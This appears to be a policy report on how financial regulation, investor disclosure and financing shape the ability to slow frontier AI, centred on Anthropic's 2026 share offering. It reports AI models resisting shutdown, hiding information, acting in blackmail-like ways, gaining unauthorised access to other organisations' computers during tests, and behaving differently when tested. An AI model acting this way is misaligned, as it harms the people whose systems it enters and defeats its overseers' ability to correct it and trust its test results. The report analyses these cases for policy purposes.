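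The committee had softened its position by then. It welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. A late change of mind would probably still miss the deadline. HM Treasury (2024) expected about six months between a recommendation from the regulators and a decision, so a recommendation made now would normally lead to a designation in mid-2027.

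The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities) choose which technology suppliers the regime covers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collected financial firms' records of their technology contracts, then assessed how important each supplier was, which functions depended on it and how easily customers could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

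Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the EU list, but officials expect that to change. In Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies were interested in joining and likely to qualify in future, but he gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

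One likely reason companies would volunteer for supervision is that banks find it easier to buy from a supplier that their own regulators examine. The British government has tried to discourage buyers from treating supervision as an endorsement. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) quotes the minister's statement that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), Tobias Adrian of the IMF supports minimum resilience standards for key providers but warns against policies that implicitly favour a small approved group, since these would deepen dependence on it.

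American bank regulators can examine some suppliers without designating them. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a supplier performs certain services for a bank, the bank's regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud office in Virginia in 2019. The Act was written for bookkeeping, cheque sorting and similar functions, so how much of an AI developer's business it covers is less clear. A model that answers customers' questions about their balances probably qualifies, but one that helps a bank's programmers write code is more doubtful. The regulator of American credit unions has had no such power since a temporary one lapsed in 2001.

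| | Britain | EU | United States (bank suppliers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury | Three EU supervisory authorities | Each bank's regulator, with no designation |
| What brings a supplier in | Disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | Systemic importance, role in key functions, difficulty of replacement | It performs certain services for a bank |
| Suppliers named by early December 2026 | 9 | 19 | No public list |
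| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None | Unknown |

The word "specialist" matters in the table because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are on the lists, also develop AI models. They are listed because of the cloud services they provide to the financial sector, and this gives no financial regulator a say over the AI models they train.

### What designation would let a regulator demand

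If the Treasury designated Anthropic or OpenAI, British regulators could collect information from the company, assess how resilient its services to financial firms are, and make and enforce rules for those services, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The company would have to manage the risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. As a last resort, the regulators could stop it from serving financial firms or set conditions on its doing so. This power would be a real threat to a company with many bank customers, but cutting the banks off could cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent.

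The EU's powers are similar. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists requests for information, investigations, inspections, recommendations and, in some circumstances, financial penalties. A supplier that refuses to hand over documents or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a developer with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

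None of these powers covers a decision to train or release a more dangerous model. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear that oversight concerns only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and that designation is not authorisation. A regulator could ask what would happen to a bank's fraud checks if the developer's computers failed, and probably whether an attacker could steal or corrupt the model the bank used. It would have much less basis for asking about an experimental model that no bank had bought, even though developers run their strongest models in research settings first.

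Supervisors of critical suppliers want services to stay on, while people who worry about losing control of AI want developers to be able to switch a model off quickly. These aims conflicted in June, when a US Commerce Department export-control order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at short notice and disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. This was an outage for any bank that relied on either model, but it also showed that a developer could withdraw its most capable models worldwide when a government insisted. A financial regulator that required uninterrupted service would make such a withdrawal harder, unless it also required banks to be able to manage without the model.

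### The climate precedent

Central banks have already had a long argument about whether one danger to society, climate change, falls within their mandates. In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, said at the Lloyd's of London insurance market that climate change could threaten financial stability. He warned that floods and storms would lead to insurance claims, that people who suffered losses might sue the companies they held responsible, and that a sudden change in policy or technology could destroy the value of coal and oil assets.

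Carney called the speech *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* because he thought the main difficulty was timing. Monetary policy has a horizon of two or three years and financial stability policy perhaps a decade, but most of the damage from climate change would come later. By the time climate change was clearly a problem for financial stability, it might be too late to do much. He mostly wanted companies to publish better information so that investors could judge the risk and governments could set policy, and he did not claim a mandate to cut emissions.

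In December 2017 eight central banks and supervisors formed the Network for Greening the Financial System to share research and methods, and more than a hundred others joined later. In Britain, the chancellor's remit letter of March 2021 told the committee that the government's economic policy included the move to a net-zero economy. A chancellor could write a similar letter about AI safety without new legislation. The letter would oblige the committee to consider the subject under its secondary objective, but would not widen the regulatory perimeter or give the committee power over any AI developer.

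John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the idea of climate financial risk was a mistake. He told a US Senate committee in 2021 that financial crises come from runs and heavy borrowing, and that nobody had explained how the climate could cause one within the few years that a bank's loans last. He argued that the climate is unlikely to surprise banks because scientists can forecast the next decade quite well, and that bad weather destroys only a small part of national output each year. In his view, officials really wanted to cut off money to fossil fuel companies, which elected legislators had declined to do. He warned that central banks would lose their political independence if they took on such causes.

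American regulators largely came to accept his conclusion, or at least his reading of their powers. The Federal Reserve joined the network in December 2020. In 2023 its chair, Jerome Powell, said that the Fed was not and would not be a "climate policymaker", and that it would be wrong to use supervision to promote a greener economy without explicit legislation. The Fed left the network in January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, saying that the network's work had spread to issues outside the Fed's mandate.

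In March 2024 the SEC's commissioners voted 3–2 to require companies to disclose climate risks, and many larger companies to disclose their emissions if these were material. Supporters presented the rule as ordinary investor protection, but states and business groups sued, arguing among other things that the SEC had no authority to issue it. Hester Peirce, a dissenting commissioner, had titled her objection to an earlier draft "We are Not the Securities and Environment Commission". The SEC suspended the rule within a month of the vote and stopped defending it in court after the change of government. In September 2025 the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.

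Much of this also applies to AI. Companies are again creating a danger whose harm would fall mostly on other people, legislatures have been slow to act, and financial regulators control money that the companies need. Cochrane's objection to making policy under the guise of financial regulation would apply just as strongly to a capital requirement whose real purpose was to slow AI.

Cochrane's argument about timing is much weaker for AI. A mortgage may come due before rising seas reach the house, but AI-enabled attacks already threaten banks, and the models' abilities have changed within months. AI is also hard to forecast, whereas he could point to decades of climate science. A supervisor could accept everything he said about climate and still, without contradiction, rank AI-enabled hacking near the top of its list of risks.

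AI risk differs from climate risk in other ways too. A bank can roughly add up the tonnes of carbon dioxide that its borrowers emit, but no one has an equivalent unit for how much a loan adds to the risk of losing control of AI, and the same data centre can run safety research or train a more dangerous model. Working through banks was attractive for climate policy partly because emissions come from millions of sources. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a legislature could regulate them directly, perhaps under a regime modelled on bank supervision.

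Carney's argument also depended on losses that appear on somebody's balance sheet. It applies to an AI-enabled attack on payments, and just about applies to a pandemic that most people survive, but it does not apply to extinction. The existential part of AI risk, which worries some people most, therefore has the weakest connection to a central bank's mandate.

### Restraint, or acting because nobody else can

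Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should hand a task to independent officials only if they can set a clear goal and check whether the officials have met it, and that big choices about what society values should stay with elected politicians. Those choices surely include how much risk from AI to accept for the sake of faster medical research and economic growth. Voters can check whether a central bank has kept inflation at 2%, but nobody could say whether it had reduced the risk of extinction by the right amount.

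A more practical objection is that bank supervisors, who are good at judging whether a lender understands its borrowers, have little experience of judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. Breeden told the Treasury Committee in a letter that the Bank works with AISI to understand how frontier agents could affect financial stability. The Bank should probably hire its own specialists to work on cyber attacks on banks, but building a second AISI to judge models that banks don't use would be harder to defend.

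Central bankers who stretch their powers also risk losing them. In 2008 the Federal Reserve used an emergency lending clause to rescue the insurer AIG. Many economists think the rescue prevented a much worse crisis, yet in 2010 Congress rewrote the clause so that the Fed could no longer use it for a single failing company. Officials who used bank rules to slow AI could likewise lose powers they would need in the next banking crisis.

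One counterargument is that legal limits matter little if the alternative is catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% a year will not be persuaded by a supervisor who says the matter is outside its legal remit. If no other authority could act, and a financial regulator could clearly reduce the danger, it would be hard to argue that the regulator should do nothing.

In some places, however, other authorities can act. The Commerce Department's June order applied directly to Anthropic's models and didn't depend on banks to carry it out. A court might still reject the order's use of export-control law, which the Mondaq article calls novel, and the order concerned access by foreigners, not the general safety of the models. Even so, it restricted a frontier model more in a day than a capital requirement could in a year. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand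 information about general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

Britain has the larger gap in authority. AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no legal power to stop a release. The Bank of England has a good reputation and real powers, but it would be a limited substitute because those powers cover only financial firms and designated suppliers, and the leading developers are mostly American. If the Bank discouraged British banks from lending to these developers, they could borrow in New York instead.

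Officials who think the danger is being neglected can still lawfully say so. FSOC can identify gaps in regulation, and its annual report includes recommendations to Congress. The Financial Policy Committee can recommend that the Treasury extend the regulatory perimeter. It can also make recommendations to people outside finance, though only the PRA and the FCA have to comply or explain why not. A central bank that used these powers to ask for proper control of frontier AI would annoy some politicians and would need better evidence than general unease, but elected representatives would still make the decision.

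## What can disclosure to investors achieve?

The SEC already has clear authority, granted by Congress in the 1930s, to make an AI developer describe its dangers to investors. Anthropic's offering in autumn 2026 was the first big test of how far that authority can help address a danger to everyone.

### How the rules work

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus that investors receive. SEC staff read a draft, often confidentially, and send the company written questions. The company answers and revises the document until the staff have no more questions. The SEC then declares the statement "effective", and the sale can go ahead.

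SEC staff check whether the disclosure is complete. They don't judge whether the shares are worth buying or whether the business is good for the world, and every prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has not approved the shares. Some states once judged the investment too. In 1980 Massachusetts kept its residents out of Apple's offering because its regulators thought the shares were too risky. In 1996 Congress stopped states from vetting shares listed on the main national exchanges.

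Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the business or the shares. If the description takes up more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. The company does not have to estimate how likely any of the risks is.

The test of materiality for events that may never happen comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Basic v. Levinson*. Basic, an industrial company, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was in talks about one. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the deal became public sued. The court held that judges should weigh both the probability of such an event and its magnitude for the company, but it set no threshold. On this reasoning, a 2% chance of losing half of a $100 billion company is an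 expected loss of $1 billion, which a reasonable investor might well want to know about. A one-in-a-million chance of the same loss is an expected loss of $50,000, so the company could probably leave it out.

This test gives human extinction the same magnitude as an ordinary bankruptcy, because shareholders, as shareholders, can lose at most the value of their shares. A 1% chance of either is an expected loss of 1% of the company's value. Other people's deaths count only if they affect the business.

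If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits something the rules require, people who bought the shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defence.

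Once listed, a company must file an annual report and interim reports during the year, and update its risk factors. The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify these reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The company must also report some events within four business days, including a material cyber attack on the company. The SEC's list of these events has no specific entry for a company's own AI model breaking into someone else's computers.

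Unlike British and EU law, American law also imposes no general duty to publish important news at once. A developer with an alarming test result could therefore often wait until its next interim report to disclose it, as long as it was not selling shares in the meantime and the result did not make its earlier statements misleading.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its IPO filing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that does this must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

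Journalists had wondered how lawyers would word a warning about catastrophic risk from AI, and in September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting one. The State of AI pointed out that the company would soon have to state what it believed the risks were, in a filing that its officers and directors signed.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misused it or let it act with too much autonomy. It also warned that models could resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways that resembled blackmail, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Because Anthropic uses AI to build AI, it said, a flaw in one model might pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate".

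The passages quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* usually describe the dangers in terms of harm to the company. Inadequate safety measures could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and an accident at another developer could damage the reputation of the whole industry. Item 105 encourages this focus because it requires a company to explain how a risk affects the company, not what extinction would mean for everyone else.

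Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company's disclosures included recent cybersecurity incidents, cited as examples of what autonomy can lead to. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) says Anthropic had reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during outside tests. It also notes that the prospectus discusses how Claude might behave differently when it detects a test, which makes the other safety results harder to trust.

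The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely for his newsletter, thezvi, and criticized it for mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of Anthropic's models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also drew attention to Anthropic's plan to have AI improve itself, which matters more than the warnings. The company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

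The widely quoted passages give no probability of catastrophe, but people at Anthropic have given some in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, has written that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A reasonable investor would surely find these views important. But they are personal guesses about something nobody can measure, and printing 10% or 25% in a prospectus might make the number seem more reliable than it is.

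### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX is an obvious comparison because it owns the AI developer xAI and had sold shares to the public only five months earlier. OpenAI is further behind. According to Siebert's *OpenAI Just Blinked–Should Investors?*, it sent the SEC a confidential draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached by early December 2026 | Listed in June | Listed on 19 November | Confidential draft, no listing planned for 2026 |
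| Money raised in the offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion | – |
| Valuation at listing | About $1.8 trillion | Above $1.5 trillion | – |
| Pages of risk factors | 38 of more than 250 | 93 of 335 | Not public |

Risk factors took up about 28% of Anthropic's filing and at most 15% of SpaceX's. The difference is weak evidence of which company is more dangerous, because Anthropic depends almost entirely on AI while SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to write about, and because a company that worries more about a danger will say more about it. If investors or regulators treated a long list of risks as a bad sign, they would reward companies for disclosing less.

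OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that the company would not list in 2026. He told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* The reason may instead have been financial. According to Siebert, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI's bankers offered it a choice between listing in late 2026 at a lower price and waiting until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion. The delay means the public still can't read how OpenAI's lawyers describe the same technology.

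### Calls for scrutiny and delay

When CNBC asked SEC chair Paul Atkins about the existential warning, he called that type of disclosure unusual and said, "I haven't seen it yet." Asianet Newsable reports that he did not comment on whether the warning was adequate, but described how his staff research a company and question it. The SEC usually publishes those questions and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after it declares a filing effective. For Anthropic that means mid-December at the earliest, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the staff pressed the company about extinction or mostly about its accounts.

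Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on 27 October. She asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). The questions covered safety, including whether the company's controls were keeping up with its models and how the new money would change the risk, and finance, including how much of its growth came from customers who were not also its investors or suppliers. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding* quotes her argument that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets". She noted that public pension funds had already raised concerns.

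Warren's most practical complaint was that people would own Anthropic shares without choosing to buy them. Index funds hold the shares in an index, and index providers had dropped their waiting periods for newly listed companies that year, so retirement savers would own part of Anthropic within weeks. Risk factors are meant to help people decide whether to invest, but most of these savers will never make that decision.

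On the same day, three House Democrats asked five companies, including Anthropic, for a list of incidents in which they had lost control of a model or someone had got around its safeguards. They also asked to be told of any new incident within 48 hours, or within 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, pointed out that neither letter created a legal obligation and that nothing suggested Warren's letter had delayed the offering. By 18 November, the day before trading began, Warren was complaining that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threats to savers and the financial system, and that regulators were "asleep at the switch".

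Others wanted to stop the sale altogether. In October, before the filing became public, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, called for a moratorium on share offerings by frontier developers. It argues that governments grant companies the privilege of limited liability on the understanding that their victims can get compensation from insurers, bonds or special funds. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, so the article concludes that the state has to act beforehand, through licences, independent tests and the power to halt a deployment. Congress would allow only licensed frontier developers to sell shares. There is precedent for this, since Congress has at various times required railways and electricity companies to get official approval before issuing securities.

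The argument for licensing is strong, but the share offering is a strange place to apply it. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a delay of a few months would hardly have interrupted its work. A company that stays private also discloses much less. Without the offering, nobody outside the company would have read the 93 pages, and Anthropic would not now have to file regular reports. The article partly answers this objection by proposing to license the frontier work of companies that are already listed, such as Alphabet and Microsoft. The licence would then account for nearly all of the proposal's effect, and the moratorium would mainly serve to press Congress to act sooner.

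The article is right that the SEC can delay an offering but can't block one because the business is dangerous. The SEC can decline to speed up the filing's approval, but the company can let the filing take effect automatically after 20 days, as several did during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. To prevent that, the SEC would have to show that the filing was false or incomplete, so it couldn't stop a company that fully and frankly disclosed how its product might kill everyone.

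### Why the share price doesn't show that the risk is small

Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 18 November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. UA.News' *Понад 80 фахівців застерегли інвесторів перед IPO компанії Anthropic* reports that more than 80 researchers, executives and academics, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, had just signed a statement calling the company reckless.

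Investors may have read the warning and not believed it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had argued in advance that buyers would demand a substantial discount if the safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*.

That is correct for an accident people would survive. If investors see a 10% chance that a disaster will bankrupt Anthropic while the rest of the economy carries on, they should pay about 10% less. They might still have bought at $83, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the danger. A 10% discount could easily go unnoticed when estimates of the company's value before the offering ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion and revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

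The argument fails for extinction, which would make every other asset worthless too. Mowshowitz writes of Anthropic's securities that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

The price also reflected the views of a small, unrepresentative group of investors. Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself, so the most enthusiastic investors could buy the whole offering even if most others thought it far too dangerous. Pessimists who stay away have no effect on the price. They could push it down by borrowing shares and selling them, but few shares are available to borrow in the first days after a listing. Some buyers probably also expected the index funds to start buying.

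Anthropic's 17% gain on its first day of trading is also weak evidence of how investors judged the warning. Banks usually price new shares a little low so that the whole offering sells, and the average American offering since 1980 has gained nearly a fifth on its first day. The warning wasn't new either, because Amodei has talked about catastrophe for years, and investors had months to take it into account.

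Even a perfectly informed market would price only part of the danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out a $1.5 trillion company and does $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders should value the company $15 billion lower because of that risk. The expected harm to the public is $500 billion, but the share price reflects none of it unless the victims can make the company pay.

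### Whom the warnings protect

Disclosure law gives buyers a chance to refuse a risk, but the public has no such choice about Anthropic's models, as DMNews points out.

The warning may even help the company, because shareholders who learned about a danger before they bought will find it hard to claim later that anyone misled them. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia University, said before the offering that adequate disclosure would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. Other victims could still sue over the product itself under a different body of law, and Anthropic has told investors that it may not be able to buy enough insurance for such claims.

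This gives lawyers a reason to include every risk they can think of. Omitting a risk that later materialises can bring a lawsuit, while adding a warning only makes the document longer. Anthropic's risk factors run to six times the length at which the SEC requires a summary. They range from extinction to the difficulty of keeping good staff, and are usually described as things that "could" happen. If every developer adopts the sentence about existential risk, investors will soon be unable to use it to judge which developer is more careful, and readers will skip it as they skip warnings about earthquakes in California.

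More detail would help investors, but some details would also help attackers. A developer that published exactly how a test model got into another company's network would be instructing anyone with a similar model. It can often avoid this by disclosing the result but not the method. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with the cryptographic weaknesses they confirmed in December, although it left banks unable to tell which of their systems were exposed.

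The SEC has already dealt with the same difficulty for cyber attacks. A company can omit technical details from its report if they would hinder its response to the attack, and it can delay the report if the attorney general decides that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Similar exceptions for AI incidents would be sensible. But companies would be tempted to use them to hide embarrassing results, so an official would need to see the full report.

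### What a signature adds

For years Anthropic could talk about human extinction in essays and interviews without much legal consequence, but directors and officers sign the registration statement for a share offering and can be sued over it. Suppose Anthropic had falsely told investors in it that it tested every model before release, and the shares fell to $40 when the truth came out. Someone who had paid $83 could claim up to $43 a share. If everyone who bought in the offering claimed that much, the total would be about $42 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company could show had other causes.

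The threat of liability works mainly before anything goes wrong. Banks and directors who may have to pay for a false statement have good reason to ask for evidence. Someone at the company then has to find out whether the safety team does what the draft disclosure claims.

Courts have also made it risky to describe a past event as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. If a developer warned that its models "could" break into other people's computers when they already had, it would invite a similar suit. This may be one reason Anthropic cited real incidents, although it had already made them public.

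Relying on shareholder lawsuits has weaknesses. Shareholders can sue a company for making a false promise about safety but not for making no promise at all, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise little. That might explain why Mowshowitz found Anthropic so modest in what it said it would sacrifice for safety. After a catastrophe, the company might also have no money left to pay its shareholders or anyone else. The SEC has made lawsuits easier to avoid by saying in September 2025 that it would no longer hold up an offering because the company required shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration.

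### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can often tell whether a company's statement about safety is true, while outsiders rarely can. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the commission, and a confidentiality agreement can count as an impediment. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money.

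In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with its staff broke this rule. According to their letter, which the Washington Post published, the agreements threatened employees with penalties for talking to regulators, required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities, and made them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures. It had already said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements, after press reports that former staff who refused to sign could lose their shares.

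Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, took up the complaint and asked OpenAI for its agreements. In 2025 he introduced a bill to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The complaint was plausible, because the SEC had already fined other companies for similar language, including a JPMorgan unit that paid $18 million in January 2024. The complaint probably made AI companies more careful about what they asked staff to sign, but at least as much of the pressure came from the press and Congress as from the SEC.

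Listing gives employees further protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company may not punish an employee for telling a manager about suspected fraud on shareholders. The SEC's programme protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the commission. So since 19 November, an Anthropic engineer who objects internally to a misleading sentence in a report has had a protection that an engineer at a private developer may lack.

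Both laws cover only reports that securities rules have been broken. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no securities complaint if the company has honestly said that its models may be dangerous. She would have one if the company had told investors that an independent team could veto the release, and managers had ignored the veto. Employees can therefore safely report more when their company's disclosures are more specific.

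### What better disclosure would contain

The Korea Times article proposes copying another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers of public companies must assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check the assessment. Under the proposal, managers would assess the controls that keep AI systems safe, and independent auditors would verify them. Anthropic has already given six outside researchers the same access as employees, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture have each promised about $1 billion over five years to expand independent assessment of AI.

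Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, but no such standard exists for whether a model will accept being shut down. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave well only during tests. Auditors could still verify simpler things, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether anyone released a model that had failed. However, the company would choose and pay its own auditor, as Enron did, which could give the auditor a reason to overlook problems.

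Counts of incidents would be more useful to investors than a longer list of possible risks. AISI's report on its July incident, for example, counts both the unauthorised actions and the test runs in which they occurred. A developer could publish similar figures each quarter, along with how serious each incident was, who noticed it and how long that took. Investors would need to read the totals carefully, because a company that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents.

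Safety spending is hard to define because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and more profitable. A company under pressure to report a large figure could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety research. The share of computing power used for testing and for research on controlling models might be a better measure, if auditors agreed on what to count.

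Companies should also tell investors who can halt a deployment, which would give nothing away to attackers. At Anthropic, Mowshowitz explains, the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. He considers the trust a good governance body but doubts that it is a safety body. A company should name the person or committee that can stop a release, list the times they have done so, and say who can overrule them. The article calling for a postponement raises another question worth answering, whether the company's computing contracts would let it pause without a penalty.

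The SEC could get much of this without a new rule. Its staff can ask about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company must already add whatever facts are needed to keep its other statements from misleading. A rule that applied to every developer would be more reliable, and the SEC could probably defend one limited to material incidents. A rule that demanded safety figures whether or not they were material would be harder to defend. The climate rule met opposition partly on such grounds, and Atkins has generally wanted companies to disclose less.

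Congress could settle the question of authority, as it did in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act told the SEC to make companies report whether minerals in their products came from in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were profiting from mines. Congress's auditors found in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in the region. A court also ruled that forcing companies to describe their own products as not "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. A law that made AI developers report the number of incidents would be less open to that challenge than one that made them call their products a threat to humanity.

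The other section required mining companies to include their safety violations in their financial reports, and to tell investors within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. Although the violations were already on a government website, Hans Christensen and three colleagues found in 2017 that the requirement cut injuries at the affected mines by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that the companies were taking more care. This is the best evidence that investor disclosure can make a dangerous business safer. However, federal inspectors visited those mines and counted the violations themselves, and no inspector in the United States has the power to do the same at an AI developer.

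## Does the financing of AI make it harder to slow down?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic will owe most of that money whether or not it releases another model.

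A developer that holds back a model for safety may lose customers to a rival with a newer one while still having to pay for the computers it rents. The companies that own those computers have often borrowed to buy them and are counting on the rent, so their lenders could lose money too. A government considering a pause would probably hear objections from developers, computer owners and lenders, and from savers whose pension funds own shares in these companies. It would also worry about economic growth, which AI investment has supported.

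The political part of this argument is still mostly a prediction. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's two best models despite the company's large commitments, although the order did not halt AI development in general.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments to fall due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the first year's payments slightly exceed a year's revenue at that pace. The Tech Portal reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

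Some of these promises are much firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic uses less computing than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), Anthropic can cancel the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them or, in Microsoft's case, for capacity that hasn't been delivered. Pausing its own work for safety reasons would not give Anthropic the right to cancel.

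Another $213.8 billion is less certain, because it can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier raising the money to build. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, are even less binding. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that either side can end them with 90 days' notice after the first few months of 2027.

At least one of Anthropic's financing arrangements would become more expensive if a pause cut its revenue. Anthropic can pay some of its rent on equipment from the chip company Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion of notes, which are debt that can be converted into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. On $10 billion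 of notes, the higher rate would cost an extra $400 million a year.

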